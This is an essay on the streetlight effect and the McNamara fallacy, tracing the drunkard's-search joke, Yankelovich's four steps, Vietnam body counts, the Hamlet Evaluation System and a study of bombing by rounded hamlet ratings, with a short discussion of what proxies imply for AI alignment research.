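# The streetlight effect and the McNamara fallacy: historical cases and what they imply for AI alignment research

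## What the streetlight effect and the McNamara fallacy are

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look, whether or not what you want is likely to be there. The McNamara fallacy is the habit of judging by whatever is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant or nonexistent. People make both mistakes in research, business, medicine and war, often without noticing, because what is easy to look at or count is usually a reasonable place to start. The streetlight effect is named after a joke, and the McNamara fallacy after Robert McNamara, who was president of the Ford Motor Company and then, from 1961 to 1968, the United States Secretary of Defense.

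### The joke and its history

In the usual telling, a policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight. After they search together for a few minutes, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he lost them there. The drunk says no, he lost them in the park, but the light is here.

Nobody knows how old the story is. In one version, Nasreddin, the wise fool of folktales across Turkey, Persia and Central Asia, loses a ring in a dark room of his house and looks for it in the yard, where there is more light. Idries Shah, a writer on Sufism (the mystical tradition within Islam), reported in 1964 that many Sufis tell the story about people who seek enlightenment in exotic places. The Persian text is undated, so it can't be used to determine whether the American joke descends from it.

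The earliest American printing of the joke known to O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, is in the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. Around midnight, an officer finds a man groping about on his hands and knees in Copley Square. The man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is looking here because "the light's better up here". In a version from October 1932 in *Boys' Life*, the Boy Scouts' magazine, a Mr Snoop looks for a five-dollar bill one block away from where he dropped it. Neither version mentions drink, which O'Toole suspects was added later to explain the man's behaviour. By 1945 the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost appeared together in a joke dictionary by Evan Esar.

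Scholars then adopted the joke as a warning. In 1964 the American philosopher Abraham Kaplan called it "the principle of the drunkard's search" in *The Conduct of Inquiry*, his book on method in the behavioural sciences. He was partly criticising philosophers of science for studying a tidy reconstruction of scientific reasoning when it would be more useful to understand how researchers actually reason. He thought behavioural scientists wasted much of their effort in the same way. The name "streetlight effect" comes from a 2010 article in *Discover*, in which the science journalist David Freedman applied it to doctors and a class of heart drugs. Freedman's drunk says only that he more likely dropped his wallet across the street, while the man in the Boston paper knows that his two dollars are on Atlantic Avenue.

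*Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post on The Universe of Disco, explains how that small difference changes the moral. If a man knows he lost his wallet in the dark alley, he is wasting his time and deceiving himself by searching under the lamp. If he doesn't know where he lost it, it makes sense to search the lit pavement first, as long as he is prepared to try the alley afterwards.

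An example with invented numbers shows how much that proviso matters. Suppose the man thinks there is a 30% chance that the wallet is under the lamp and a 70% chance that it is in the alley. If it is under the lamp, an hour's search there has a 90% chance of finding it. If it is in the alley, an hour's search in the dark has a 20% chance. His chance of success in the first hour is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% under the lamp and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% in the alley, so he should start under the lamp even though the wallet is probably in the alley. Before he searched, there was a 3% chance (0.3 × 0.1) that the wallet was under the lamp and he would miss it, and a 70% chance that it was in the alley. If he finds nothing, the probability that it is under the lamp therefore drops to 3/73, or about 4%. A second hour there would succeed less than 4% of the time, compared with about 19% in the alley, so he should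 move to the alley even though it is still dark.

Someone looking for a lost wallet under a streetlight can easily tell when to look elsewhere, because they can see that the pavement is empty. But a scientist who works where the instruments are good will nearly always find something and can publish it, so they get no similar sign that they are looking in the wrong place.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought the joke described science fairly and was no criticism of it. Science looks where the light is, he said, and "It has no other choice." He was assuming that an hour of searching in the dark finds nothing, so that the lit ground offers the only chance, however small. This defence works where no method exists for searching the dark, but it works badly where a slow and unpleasant method exists that people would rather not use. It also leaves out the possibility of putting up another lamp.

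### Yankelovich's four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who studied public attitudes for business clients, coined the name "McNamara fallacy". He used it in "The New Odds", a speech to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971, and again in an article in the trade magazine *Sales Management* on 15 November. Later writers, such as Stavrow in *The McNamara Fallacy*, credit his passage on the fallacy to a 1972 publication, *Corporate Priorities*, but the speech is earlier. The historian David Hackett Fischer had already written of a "quantitative fallacy" in 1970, and people now use the two names for the same thing.

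In the speech Yankelovich described what happens when managers apply McNamara's discipline too literally:

1. They measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this "okay as far as it goes".
2. They disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number, which is "artificial and misleading".
3. They presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. "This is blindness."
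4. They say that what is hard to measure does not exist. "This is suicide."

Retellings tend to omit half of step 2. *The McNamara Fallacy*, Jono's piece for an illustrated newsletter, reduces the step to disregarding what we can't measure and leaves out assigning it a made-up score. That half is worth keeping because a manager who scores an intangible this way can say in a meeting that it wasn't ignored. The score looks like a measurement, but it may carry no more information than a blank would.

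The steps also change from actions to beliefs half-way down. People often knowingly leave something out of a calculation for lack of time, and if they remember doing so, they can still allow for it. Once they believe it is unimportant, they have no reason to go back. Yankelovich called it "a short, fatal step" from admitting that some intangibles can't be put into a computer to saying "Let's measure what we can and forget about the intangibles."

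The evidence better supports Ford than the Vietnam War as the source of Yankelovich's idea, though Vietnam became the standard illustration. Yankelovich had worked with Ford in McNamara's time. The example in his article, as Jono retells it, was research on small cars that contained both figures and findings about what small cars meant to people. When Ford's people assessed the research, they kept the figures and dropped the findings on meaning, though Yankelovich thought the figures less significant. A reader of Sketchplanations, the newsletter in question, asked which of McNamara's policies the charge referred to, and the reply was that by Yankelovich's own account the name came from Ford and not from the conduct of the war. Many readers still take the name as a verdict on the war, and some say he was explaining the American defeat. The speech can hardly have been an explanation of the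 defeat, since he gave it in October 1971 and Saigon did not fall until 1975. But Yankelovich did tell his audience that people had celebrated McNamara's method "in business and in government", and few listeners in 1971 would have heard the name without thinking of the Pentagon.

Yankelovich used numbers himself, and he called McNamara "one of our most distinguished citizens". *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a speech he gave to the same club about public confidence that business could balance profit with service to the public. His studies found that this confidence fell from an average of 56% in the years up to 1969 to 29% in 1970. Such confidence is intangible, but he had measured it through research. He objected to making up arbitrary figures and to ignoring what was hard to measure.

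### Three different errors

People use "streetlight effect" and "McNamara fallacy" loosely, often together with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The three terms refer to different mistakes, which have different remedies.

The streetlight effect is the mistake of looking in the wrong place because it is easier to look there. For example, a programmer spends a week speeding up a part of a program that is easy to speed up, while the delay comes from another part. Every measurement the programmer takes may be correct, and the program does get a little faster, but fixing the delay requires looking elsewhere. Jono gives the case of a firm that keeps improving a product it knows, when an uncertain new one might matter more.

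The McNamara fallacy is judging progress by a number that leaves out most of what you care about. People can commit it even when they are working on the right problem. American commanders in Vietnam committed it when they judged progress by counting enemy dead. Cyclists do the same when they choose a bicycle by its weight, which a shop can state to the gram and buyers can easily compare, whereas handling and ease of maintenance take months to find out about. Weighing the bicycle more carefully would not help. The buyer has to consider handling too, even if a test ride gives only a rough impression of it.

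Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." "Target" here means a figure people are ordered to hit, rather than the outcome they want. More clearly, a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once people or systems are rewarded for improving the measure. Suppose a town's recorded crime is a fair guide to its actual crime. If the mayor then makes police jobs depend on the figure, officers have a reason to leave crimes off the books or record them as something milder. The figure falls, but nobody is safer. The remedy is to change the reward or have someone with no stake in the figure keep the records.

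It helps to imagine removing the reward for a good number when distinguishing a McNamara fallacy from a Goodhart problem. Crime figures distorted by the reward would become informative again, so they are a Goodhart problem. Judging a bicycle's handling by its weight is a McNamara fallacy, because weight would still be a poor measure of handling.

Real cases mix these errors, and people apply the labels loosely. Freedman describes doctors who gave heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, and who took a steady heartbeat for success. Freedman called this the streetlight effect, but it is closer to the McNamara fallacy, because the doctors were treating the right patients for the right disease and judging the results by the wrong measure.

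### Targets, proxies and the link between them

Each of these errors involves a target and a proxy. The target is what people want to know or achieve, such as fewer deaths, victory in a war, or a safe AI system. A proxy is something easier to measure or study that people use in its place. Some proxies are closer to the target than others. A reader's comment at Sketchplanations illustrates this with the levels that evaluators use for something like a job-training programme. They can count the places in the classroom, the people who graduate, or the graduates who find jobs, but they want to know how many people found jobs who would not have found them without the programme. Each of these numbers is harder to get than the one before, and no register contains the last, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

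Reliability is agreement between repeated or independent measurements, and validity is whether they measure the target. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable but gives the wrong weight. Richard Hamming, an American mathematician whom Jono quotes, observed that schools find training easy to measure and education hard, so final exams lean towards training. Two examiners might agree on every mark in such an exam, and the marks would still be a poor measure of education. Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity because it takes only a second measurement, while checking validity requires some independent view of the target. People can therefore easily mistake reliability for proof that a measurement is valid.

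Some proxies are things to study rather than numbers, such as a flight simulator used in place of an aircraft or a mouse in place of a patient. What people learn from such a proxy transfers if it also holds for the target. A pilot's skill in the simulator may transfer to an ordinary landing but not to one in a violent crosswind that the simulator reproduces badly.

The same terms apply to a dispute about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Prosaic alignment is the part of that work that studies and adjusts systems built with current methods. Some critics think the outcome will depend on other problems, which they call the hard parts and expect from AI far more capable than people, such as changing goals or undetectable deception. One of these critics, the researcher John Wentworth, accuses most of the field of searching under the streetlight.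 In the critics' view, today's systems are a proxy, and what researchers learn from them may not transfer to far more capable AI.

Nearly everyone who studies something difficult relies on a proxy, and some proxies have worked extremely well, so it is a weak criticism to say only that alignment researchers rely on one. The question is which conditions separated the useful proxies from the misleading ones, and which of those conditions hold in alignment research.

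To answer it, one needs four facts about each historical case: what the target was, what the proxy was, whether anyone had checked the link between them, and how soon an error would have shown. Checking the link means measuring the target itself, at least occasionally, and seeing whether the proxy moved with it. How soon an error shows matters because a bad proxy that fails within a week misleads people for only a week. For the man in Copley Square, the target was his two dollars and the proxy was good light. He could have checked, since he remembered where he had dropped the money, and he would have known by morning that he was wrong. A doctor who relies on a measurement that diverges from survival only after several years gets no such early warning and goes on prescribing in the meantime.

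## Enemy body counts in the Vietnam War

American commanders in Vietnam could not judge their progress by territory on a map, as generals can in most wars. From 1965 their troops fought to keep the government of South Vietnam in power against the Viet Cong, a communist guerrilla movement in the South, and against North Vietnamese army units that came to help it. The United States did not intend to conquer the North, and on paper its ally already held the South. A battalion could drive the enemy out of a valley, leave, and learn a month later that they were back. Many guerrillas were farmers by day. The goal was a South Vietnamese government that could survive, and nobody could measure from week to week how close that was.

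General William Westmoreland, who led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, adopted a strategy of attrition. He aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, until it had to give up. His troops' main tactic was "search and destroy", which meant finding enemy units, fighting them and moving on. Since these operations held no ground, officers judged them by the number of enemy dead, the body count.

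### The crossover point

The test of the strategy was whether enemy losses passed the crossover point, the rate above which they exceeded the supply of new recruits from southern villages and soldiers sent from the North. Below that rate, the enemy's army would not shrink, however many of its soldiers died.

At the start of 1967 some officials thought the enemy was losing men faster than it could replace them. Robert Komer, a White House adviser, suspected this in a memorandum described in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. That spring Westmoreland asked for more troops, and the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, headed by the economist Alain Enthoven, estimated what the extra troops would achieve. MACV and the intelligence agencies agreed that the enemy could replace 3,265 losses a week indefinitely.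 The office started from the unusually high enemy losses of January to March 1967 and assumed that losses would rise in proportion to allied strength.

| Force | Americans in South Vietnam | Projected enemy losses per week | Compared with 3,265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already approved | 483,000 | 3,188 | 77 short |
| Westmoreland's "minimum essential" | 559,000 | 3,404 | 139 over |
| Westmoreland's "optimum" | 676,000 | 3,696 | 431 over |

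Even the largest force would have reduced the enemy by only 431 people a week, or about 22,000 a year. MACV had recently put enemy strength at about 280,000, so eliminating them would have taken more than twelve years, or nearly forty years with the "minimum essential" force. These were the favourable figures, since at the average loss rate of 1966 the enemy would have lost 2,265 people a week against the minimum force, a thousand short of the crossover point.

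A small counting error could also have erased the margin. If the true losses were 12% lower than the 3,696 in the last row, the largest force would have only broken even.

### How units counted the dead

After a fight, the unit searched the ground and reported the number of bodies to its headquarters, which passed it up to Saigon. The Viet Cong carried away their dead when they could, and artillery and aircraft killed people whom no American saw, so much of the count was guesswork. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints a study in which analysts read the commanders' reports on 77 American operations that ended between January and October 1966. The reports claimed 9,458 enemy killed or captured, but their narratives accounted for only 3,600. For the other 62%, the narratives either described no fight that could have produced the casualties or were too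 vague to use. Officers writing in a hurry may have left real deaths out of the narratives, so the gap doesn't prove that casualties were invented, but it does mean that nobody in Washington could have checked most of the count.

Officers had an incentive to inflate body counts because superiors used them to compare units, and a low count could hurt a career. In a 1970 Army study of military professionalism, junior officers described quotas and orders to recount until the number was high enough. Philip Caputo, a former Marine officer, recalled the rule of thumb in his memoir *A Rumor of War*: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC." In areas that commanders had declared free-fire zones, official reports counted everyone killed as an enemy. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta, the 9th Infantry Division reported more than 10,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. The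 Army's Inspector General estimated that the operation caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Chuck Hagel, a sergeant in that division who later became Secretary of Defense, said commanders measured their success by the count.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed 173 generals who had served in Vietnam and published the results in 1977. Of those who replied, 61% said that units often inflated the body count. One called it "a fake – totally worthless", and another blamed the inflation on McNamara's and Westmoreland's interest in the count. Later accounts sometimes say that 61% called the counts "grossly exaggerated", but that phrase seems to come from one general's written comment. The junior officers had said much the same in 1970, during the war, which is some evidence that the generals were not just blaming the body count for a lost war in hindsight.

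Estimates of how much the body counts were inflated vary widely. The official American total was 950,765 communist soldiers killed from 1965 to 1974, which Defense Department officials thought they should cut by 30%. The historian Christian Appy holds that commanders exaggerated by 100%. Vietnam's defence ministry reports 849,018 military deaths between 1955 and 1975, about a third of them outside combat, and at least 300,000 soldiers are missing. That would put combat deaths between 570,000 and 900,000, depending on whether the ministry's figure already includes the missing. The American total may therefore have been closer to the truth than many of the individual reports it was compiled from. Even if it was roughly right, it could have included thousands of farmers and omitted thousands of soldiers whose comrades had buried them.

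Washington knew about the exaggeration. The Pentagon history acknowledges that the counts overstated enemy losses but still relies on them for the trend, because "the bias is reasonably consistent". That is a fair defence for a trend, since a steady exaggeration doesn't hide a rise or a fall. It doesn't justify using the counts to identify the crossover point, which meant comparing the level of losses with a fixed threshold of 3,265.

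The inflation of body counts was a Goodhart problem, and the counts would have become more accurate if the Army had stopped rewarding high ones. But even accurate counts would have been little help in judging whether villagers supported the government in Saigon, or whether Hanoi was willing to go on losing soldiers.

### The dispute over enemy strength

MACV also needed to know the enemy's total strength to tell whether it was shrinking. In 1966 Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compared MACV's estimate of about 280,000 with captured documents, interrogations and records of defectors. He concluded that the true number was at least twice as high. The CIA and MACV mostly agreed about the full-time soldiers but disagreed about the part-time village militia and the Viet Cong's political workers, whom MACV did not want to count as combatants.

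The crossover claim depended on the answer in two ways. First, if there were 560,000 enemies, eliminating them at the table's rate of 431 a week would have taken 25 years. Second, the body count included militiamen killed by American troops, so if the estimate of enemy strength left out the militia, MACV was subtracting their deaths from a total that had never included them.

The dispute ran through 1967, while the intelligence agencies produced 22 drafts of a joint estimate. MACV held to its lower numbers, which supported the administration's message to voters that the enemy was wearing down. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, also wanted the military's cooperation on the bombing of North Vietnam. At a conference in Saigon late that year, his representative accepted MACV's figures, an agreement Adams called "a monument of deceit".

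In January 1968 communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Afterwards the CIA adopted totals close to those Adams had recommended. Defenders of the lower figures argue that the militia mattered less than Adams thought, because fewer than a quarter of the people in his count took part in the offensive. They may be right, and the offensive doesn't show how many militiamen there were. But the number of attackers surprised the Americans and the South Vietnamese, after officials had spent a year describing an enemy in decline.

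### What the Pentagon's own analysts found

The Systems Analysis articles complicate the usual moral of this story, that people obsessed with numbers forgot everything else. The analysts asked who started the fights, which the body count did not measure.

A study published in May 1967 covered 56 firefights from 1966 that involved a platoon or more, and drew on detailed accounts by military writers who had studied the battles. In 37 of them (66%), the enemy had attacked an American position, ambushed a moving unit, or opened fire on troops as they landed. In another seven, Americans walked into a concealed enemy who was expecting them. In all, the enemy knowingly stood and fought in 47 of the 56 firefights (84%). A separate Army study of other battles found that the enemy had started 88% of them.

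If the enemy mostly chose when to fight, they could also choose roughly how many soldiers to lose. Enthoven's office thought the enemy could hold their losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the Americans did, far below the 3,265 they could replace. Extra troops would then do little to raise enemy losses. Between the first and last quarters of 1966, allied strength rose 23% but enemy losses rose only 13%.

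A September 1968 article tested the idea with monthly data from January 1966 to June 1968. If the Americans held the initiative, more people on both sides should have died in the months when American and allied units mounted more operations. If the enemy held it, deaths should have followed the number of enemy attacks. Enemy attacks accounted for about 84% of the monthly variation in enemy deaths and 87% of the variation in American deaths, while large allied operations that met the enemy accounted for only 7% and 10%. The time allied battalions spent on operations accounted for about 39% of the variation in enemy deaths, so American effort mattered somewhat.

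These correlations need careful interpretation. The analysts' equation implied that about 30 enemy soldiers died in every small attack, which seems too many. They explained that in months when the enemy wanted to fight, it attacked more often and also stood its ground more often when the Americans came looking for it. The Army Staff objected that the comparison was unfair because an allied operation counted once even if it included a dozen fights. They also argued that an army that uses its freedom mainly to avoid battle does not dominate the battlefield. Systems Analysis answered that this second argument suited a war like Korea, but that in a long guerrilla war, an army that can keep its losses bearable may only need to wait.

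The first objection was a good one, since a crude measure of American activity would make that activity look unimportant. A third study, in May 1969, avoided the problem by examining 68 engagements one at a time. The enemy had started 68% of them, and those fights accounted for 77% of the enemy's deaths and 84% of the American deaths. The sample contained more big battles than usual, but the results were similar to those from comparing monthly totals. The enemy often lost a third to a half of the unit involved when it chose to fight. The analysts estimated that it could have avoided about 63% of its deaths in the sample by not attacking.

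MACV could have learned this earlier from its own officers, who kept saying it. In 1965 General William DePuy told McNamara that the more often search-and-destroy operations succeeded, the less often the Viet Cong would stand and fight. But MACV's reporting system recorded every fight in the area of a large American operation as started by the Americans, whoever had fired first. On 4 May 1967 Enthoven wrote to McNamara that he was surprised "MACV has ignored this type of information in discussing force levels".

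Part of the failure in Vietnam was ignoring measurements. The enemy's control over its own losses was measurable, and a small office measured it using a few dozen battle narratives. The office sent about 350 copies of its report each month to readers in the Pentagon, Saigon, the State Department and the White House. Besides paying more attention to intangibles, it would have helped to count who started the fights.

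The analysts' finding held for only part of the war. When they repeated the analysis in January 1970, enemy attacks accounted for only 22% of the variation in American deaths since July 1968, and allied operations accounted for 66% of the variation in enemy deaths. They suggested that American tactics had improved and that years of losses, especially in the 1968 offensives, had worn down the enemy's trained soldiers. So attrition did damage the communist forces, most of all when they chose to attack in the open.

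Analysts and soldiers did not always take the sides that the usual story gives them. In June 1967 Systems Analysis recommended more small, hidden patrols because Marine patrols of this kind had inflicted 36 losses for each one they suffered, compared with 6.7 for conventional operations. The Army's operations staff warned against relying on the body count, replying that killing was not conclusive evidence of progress and that the security of the population and control of roads and waterways were better measures.

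Enthoven did not think the war came down to numbers. In a draft memorandum of 1 May 1967, he began his case against more troops with Vietnamese nationalism, which he called the strongest political current in the world. He described the war as a race between building a South Vietnamese nation and losing the American public's support, and he wanted to limit casualties and spending so that support would last longer. In an interview the following year, he said that analysis should inform judgment, not replace it (Enthoven, 1968, *Oral History Transcript*).

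### Two warnings to McNamara

The best-known dissents come from second-hand accounts. In early 1962, as the story goes, McNamara showed a list of measures for following the war to Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general with long experience of guerrilla wars in Asia. Lansdale said it lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled that in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased it, remarking sarcastically that he couldn't measure it. The story appears in the opening pages of Rufus Phillips's memoir *Why Vietnam Matters*, published 46 years later.

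The journalist David Halberstam tells the other in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA official, briefed McNamara every week in 1964. One day, after McNamara pressed him for still more figures, FitzGerald said he thought most of the statistics were meaningless and the war would be much harder than people expected. McNamara nodded and never asked him to brief again.

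Both stories fit Yankelovich's later steps so closely that retelling may have altered them, though they may still be true. They don't show that McNamara refused all unwelcome advice, and the documents from 1967 suggest he didn't. When Enthoven brought him the case against more troops, McNamara was already thinking along the same lines and had asked another aide, John McNaughton, to draft the political argument for the President. He asked Enthoven for more detail on the enemy's control of the fighting. The Pentagon also tried to measure how secure the countryside was by rating its hamlets.

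### Would better measures have changed the outcome?

The historian Gregory Daddis argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the Army collected an enormous amount of data in Vietnam without working out which of it showed whether the strategy was succeeding. On this account, the body count was one bad measure among many, and the larger mistake was confusing data collection with understanding. If the Army had first decided what progress would look like, it might have seen much sooner that it was making little.

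Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon Papers project, and the political scientist Richard Betts give bad information a smaller role. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), they argue that presidents and their senior advisers were rarely fooled about their chances. They escalated because they thought losing South Vietnam was unacceptable, and they did roughly what was needed to postpone defeat. On their account, more accurate reports of poor progress would not have changed the policy, because it never depended on expecting victory.

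The decisions of 1967 mostly support Gelb and Betts. McNamara had good evidence that more troops could not bring about the crossover, and he believed it. The administration still settled on a compromise, which a heading in the Pentagon history describes as "Slightly More of the Same". McNamara's doubts may have kept the increase smaller than Westmoreland wanted, but they did not end the strategy. It is harder to say what would have happened if MACV had reached the same conclusion, since Washington would have found it difficult to overrule a pessimistic commander.

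Daddis makes the stronger argument about how the Army fought. The body count shaped what officers asked of their men even after the analysis had discredited it. Speedy Express began in December 1968, a year and a half after Enthoven's memorandum. Better measures might not have saved the government in Saigon, but a division that gained nothing from a high body count would have had less reason to report dead civilians as enemy soldiers, and perhaps less reason to kill them.

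## Rating the security of Vietnamese hamlets

McNamara also wanted to know who governed the countryside, which the body count did not measure. In October 1966 he asked the CIA to design a computerised system for measuring progress in pacification, the official word for bringing rural people under the Saigon government's control and winning their support. As Belcher recounts in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, the Marines already kept paper records of this kind near the border with North Vietnam, including intangibles such as villagers' attitudes to the government. McNamara wanted similar reports for the whole country, hamlet by hamlet. (A hamlet was a small settlement, and several made up a village.) Two programmers and a CIA officer, George Allen, designed the Hamlet Evaluation System in two weeks. It ran from January 1967 to 1973.

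### The monthly worksheet

South Vietnam had more than 11,000 hamlets in about 235 districts. In each district, an American military adviser worked alongside the Vietnamese district chief and graded the hamlets every month on 18 indicators, three under each of six headings: enemy military activity, enemy political activity, the hamlet's defences, local government, health and education, and economic development. For each indicator he chose the closest of five descriptions, graded from E (worst) to A (best). A hamlet earned an A for enemy incidents if there had been none that month in the village, near the hamlet or on the routes to the village. It got an E for economic programmes if nobody had started any, and an A if most were well advanced and people were taking part. The adviser recorded problems such as corruption, refugees and misconduct by allied troops on the back of the sheet. If the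 Viet Cong controlled a hamlet outright, he marked it "VC" and gave it no grades.

Provincial advisers reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where staff punched one card for each hamlet. Machines averaged the 18 grades into an overall rating and printed tables and maps that marked each hamlet with a letter. Officials could then say what share of the population lived in secure hamlets and whether that share had risen since the month before.

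### Checking the advisers against other observers

The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company, to find out how far it could trust the ratings. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the study. According to *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), two sets of interviewers went into the field in 1967 and kept apart so that villagers would not connect them. American teams, each with a Special Forces officer and a civilian analyst, questioned the advisers in 40 districts and promised them anonymity. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University interviewed 543 residents and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets.

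Interviews with 40 advisers showed how they arrived at their grades. Of the 39 who gave figures, 16 visited at least 80% of their hamlets in a month, but 13 visited fewer than 60%. They spent between 45 minutes and 40 hours compiling the report. More than half had no training in Vietnamese. They relied most on their own knowledge of the district, then on the Vietnamese district chief. Of the 40, 28 found it hard to match what happened in a hamlet to the descriptions on the form.

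The analysts then used the students' interviews to grade each hamlet by the official guidelines in three ways. They averaged the grades implied by the residents' answers, averaged those implied by the hamlet chief's answers, and chose their own rating between the highest and lowest grades from the interviews. They then correlated each set of ratings with the advisers' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean that knowing one didn't help predict the other.

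| Compared with the advisers' ratings | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | too little information | too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and his team concluded that the system was a reasonably reliable guide to trends in security and less reliable on development. Only the correlations for security were individually statistically significant. Advisers and analysts agreed best on enemy attacks (0.54) and fairly well on education (0.39), which the team attributed to classrooms and pupils being easy to count. On misconduct by allied troops, the correlation was slightly below zero, whichever of the students' interviews with villagers and their chiefs the analysts used.

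The study's favourable verdict on the system as a whole rested partly on a weaker comparison. The adviser's overall rating was within one letter grade of the residents' in 68.9% of the hamlets. Pool and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced 66.8%, because most hamlets in the sample were Bs or Cs.

They argued that these correlations understate how accurate the advisers were, because the ratings used for comparison also contained errors. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the correlation between the ratings is the product of each one's correlation with the truth. A correlation of 0.53 could then come from two ratings that each correlate at about 0.73 with actual security. But the errors were probably not independent. Of the 40 advisers, 18 named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources, and a chief who told the adviser that all was well had good reason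 to tell a visiting student the same. Shared errors like this raise the correlation without making either rating more accurate.

The team looked hard for inflated ratings and found no evidence of them. Ratings did not drift upwards over an adviser's tour, as they might have if he wanted to show progress. Provincial officers denied judging advisers by their hamlets' grades, and only one of the 40 advisers said he considered how his superior would take a rating. Two said the district chief had pressed them to change ratings, without success. This is better evidence than anyone had for the body count, though much of it consists of officers vouching for their own honesty, and the team could not rule out that advisers left declines unreported. Pool and his colleagues also warned of the problem described by Goodhart's law while the measure was still fairly sound. As the ratings became more prominent,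 they wrote, provincial officers who knew little about a district might start using them to judge its adviser, and they urged the Army to prevent this.

Even honest advisers could be too optimistic. They gave higher ratings than the other observers for development and overall, though not for security. They rated 41% of hamlets with more than 2,500 people more than a full grade above the analysts' rating, compared with 21% of hamlets with fewer than 1,000. The team suggested that a large hamlet nearly always had some government activity for the adviser to look at, which would make the difference a small streetlight effect.

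Pool's team thought that consistently optimistic ratings would not distort the trend, the same argument the Pentagon's historians used to defend the body count. The team's test could not show whether this was true, because it compared hamlets with one another rather than tracking changes in the same hamlet over time.

### Agreement without a standard

Pool and his colleagues said at the outset that they had tested the system's reliability but not its validity, because there was no independent standard for judging how pacified a hamlet really was.

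Suppose nobody has attacked a hamlet for six months, and the adviser, the hamlet chief and the analyst all agree that there were no incidents. The guerrillas may have gone, or they may be collecting taxes and recruits there so easily that they have no reason to attack. More interviews about incidents would not show which is true. The students also could not safely visit any hamlets rated E or VC, so the study did not test the ratings where the enemy was strongest.

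Some advisers complained that they could not record on the form whether people were loyal to the government. This was roughly the "x-factor" that Lansdale is supposed to have asked McNamara to include in 1962. The system was a serious attempt to cover politics, schools and welfare as well as fighting, but its indicators mostly described what the government was doing in a hamlet. Advisers pointed out that it gave little credit even to Catholic schools or private businesses, which in some districts did more for people than official programmes.

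The rating system may also have counted refugees as newly secured people. At a press conference in Saigon on 1 December 1967, a journalist told Robert Komer, who by then ran the pacification programme, that the population counted as secure had grown by about 500,000 that year and that about 500,000 people had moved into refugee camps. Komer did not deny that these might be the same people. He replied that "it is a matter of the definition of a refugee" and that people who came into secure areas did improve the figures.

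Suppose a district has 10,000 people, 6,000 of them in secure hamlets and 4,000 in contested ones. Bombing drives 1,000 people out of the contested hamlets and into a camp beside the district town. The secure population rises from 60% to 70%, although the government hasn't gained control of a single hamlet. This could happen even if every grade in the district were correct and every observer agreed with it. Allen, who had helped design the system, said in 1985 that about 2,000 of its original 13,000 hamlets had disappeared, which he blamed largely on American military operations and bombing.

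The ratings also gave no warning of the Tet Offensive, and public criticism grew. In December 1968 Congressman John Tunney reported that the system could not give an accurate picture, and Belcher quotes his verdict of "Garbage in, garbage out". Tunney argued that advisers left after 12 months, that their replacements had little training, and that villagers had good reason to fear answering a foreign soldier's questions about security.

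### A formula and its rounding errors

After revisions in 1969 and 1971, advisers no longer graded the hamlets themselves. Instead, they answered more specific questions, such as whether armed enemy forces had entered the inhabited part of the hamlet that month, or whether the village chief was regularly there at night as well as during the day. Headquarters in Saigon turned the answers into a rating, using a computer that combined the answers to 169 questions by a Bayesian method. Such methods generally start with a probability for each possible rating and revise it based on the answers. The score could be any number from 1 to 5, with low scores for insecure hamlets, and the computer rounded it to the nearest whole number before printing it.

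Using a formula removed the differences between lenient and strict graders, because the same answers produced the same rating in every district. But there was still no standard of pacification, so somebody had to decide how much a chief who slept elsewhere should count against a hamlet.

The Air Force used the printed rating as one of several factors in planning its weekly bombing missions. To measure the effects of the bombing, Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared hamlets whose scores were just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. A hamlet that scored 2.49 was printed as a 2, and one that scored 2.51 was printed as a 3. The two were practically alike, but the one with the lower printed rating was more likely to be bombed. Comparing all bombed hamlets with the others would have been misleading, because the Air Force tended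 to bomb places where the insurgency was already strong.

The rounding changed the odds of bombing but didn't determine which hamlets were bombed, so estimating the effect of bombing takes one more step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Air Force bombed ten more of every 100 hamlets just below the threshold than just above it, and that two more of every 100 ended up with a guerrilla squad. If the printed rating affected hamlets only through bombing, the extra bombings produced one squad for every five hamlets bombed. Economists call the printed rating, used in this way, an instrument.

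Dell and Querubin estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount in their sample:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 (sample average 38%) |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Government collects taxes | −25 |
| Access to primary school | −16 |
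| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

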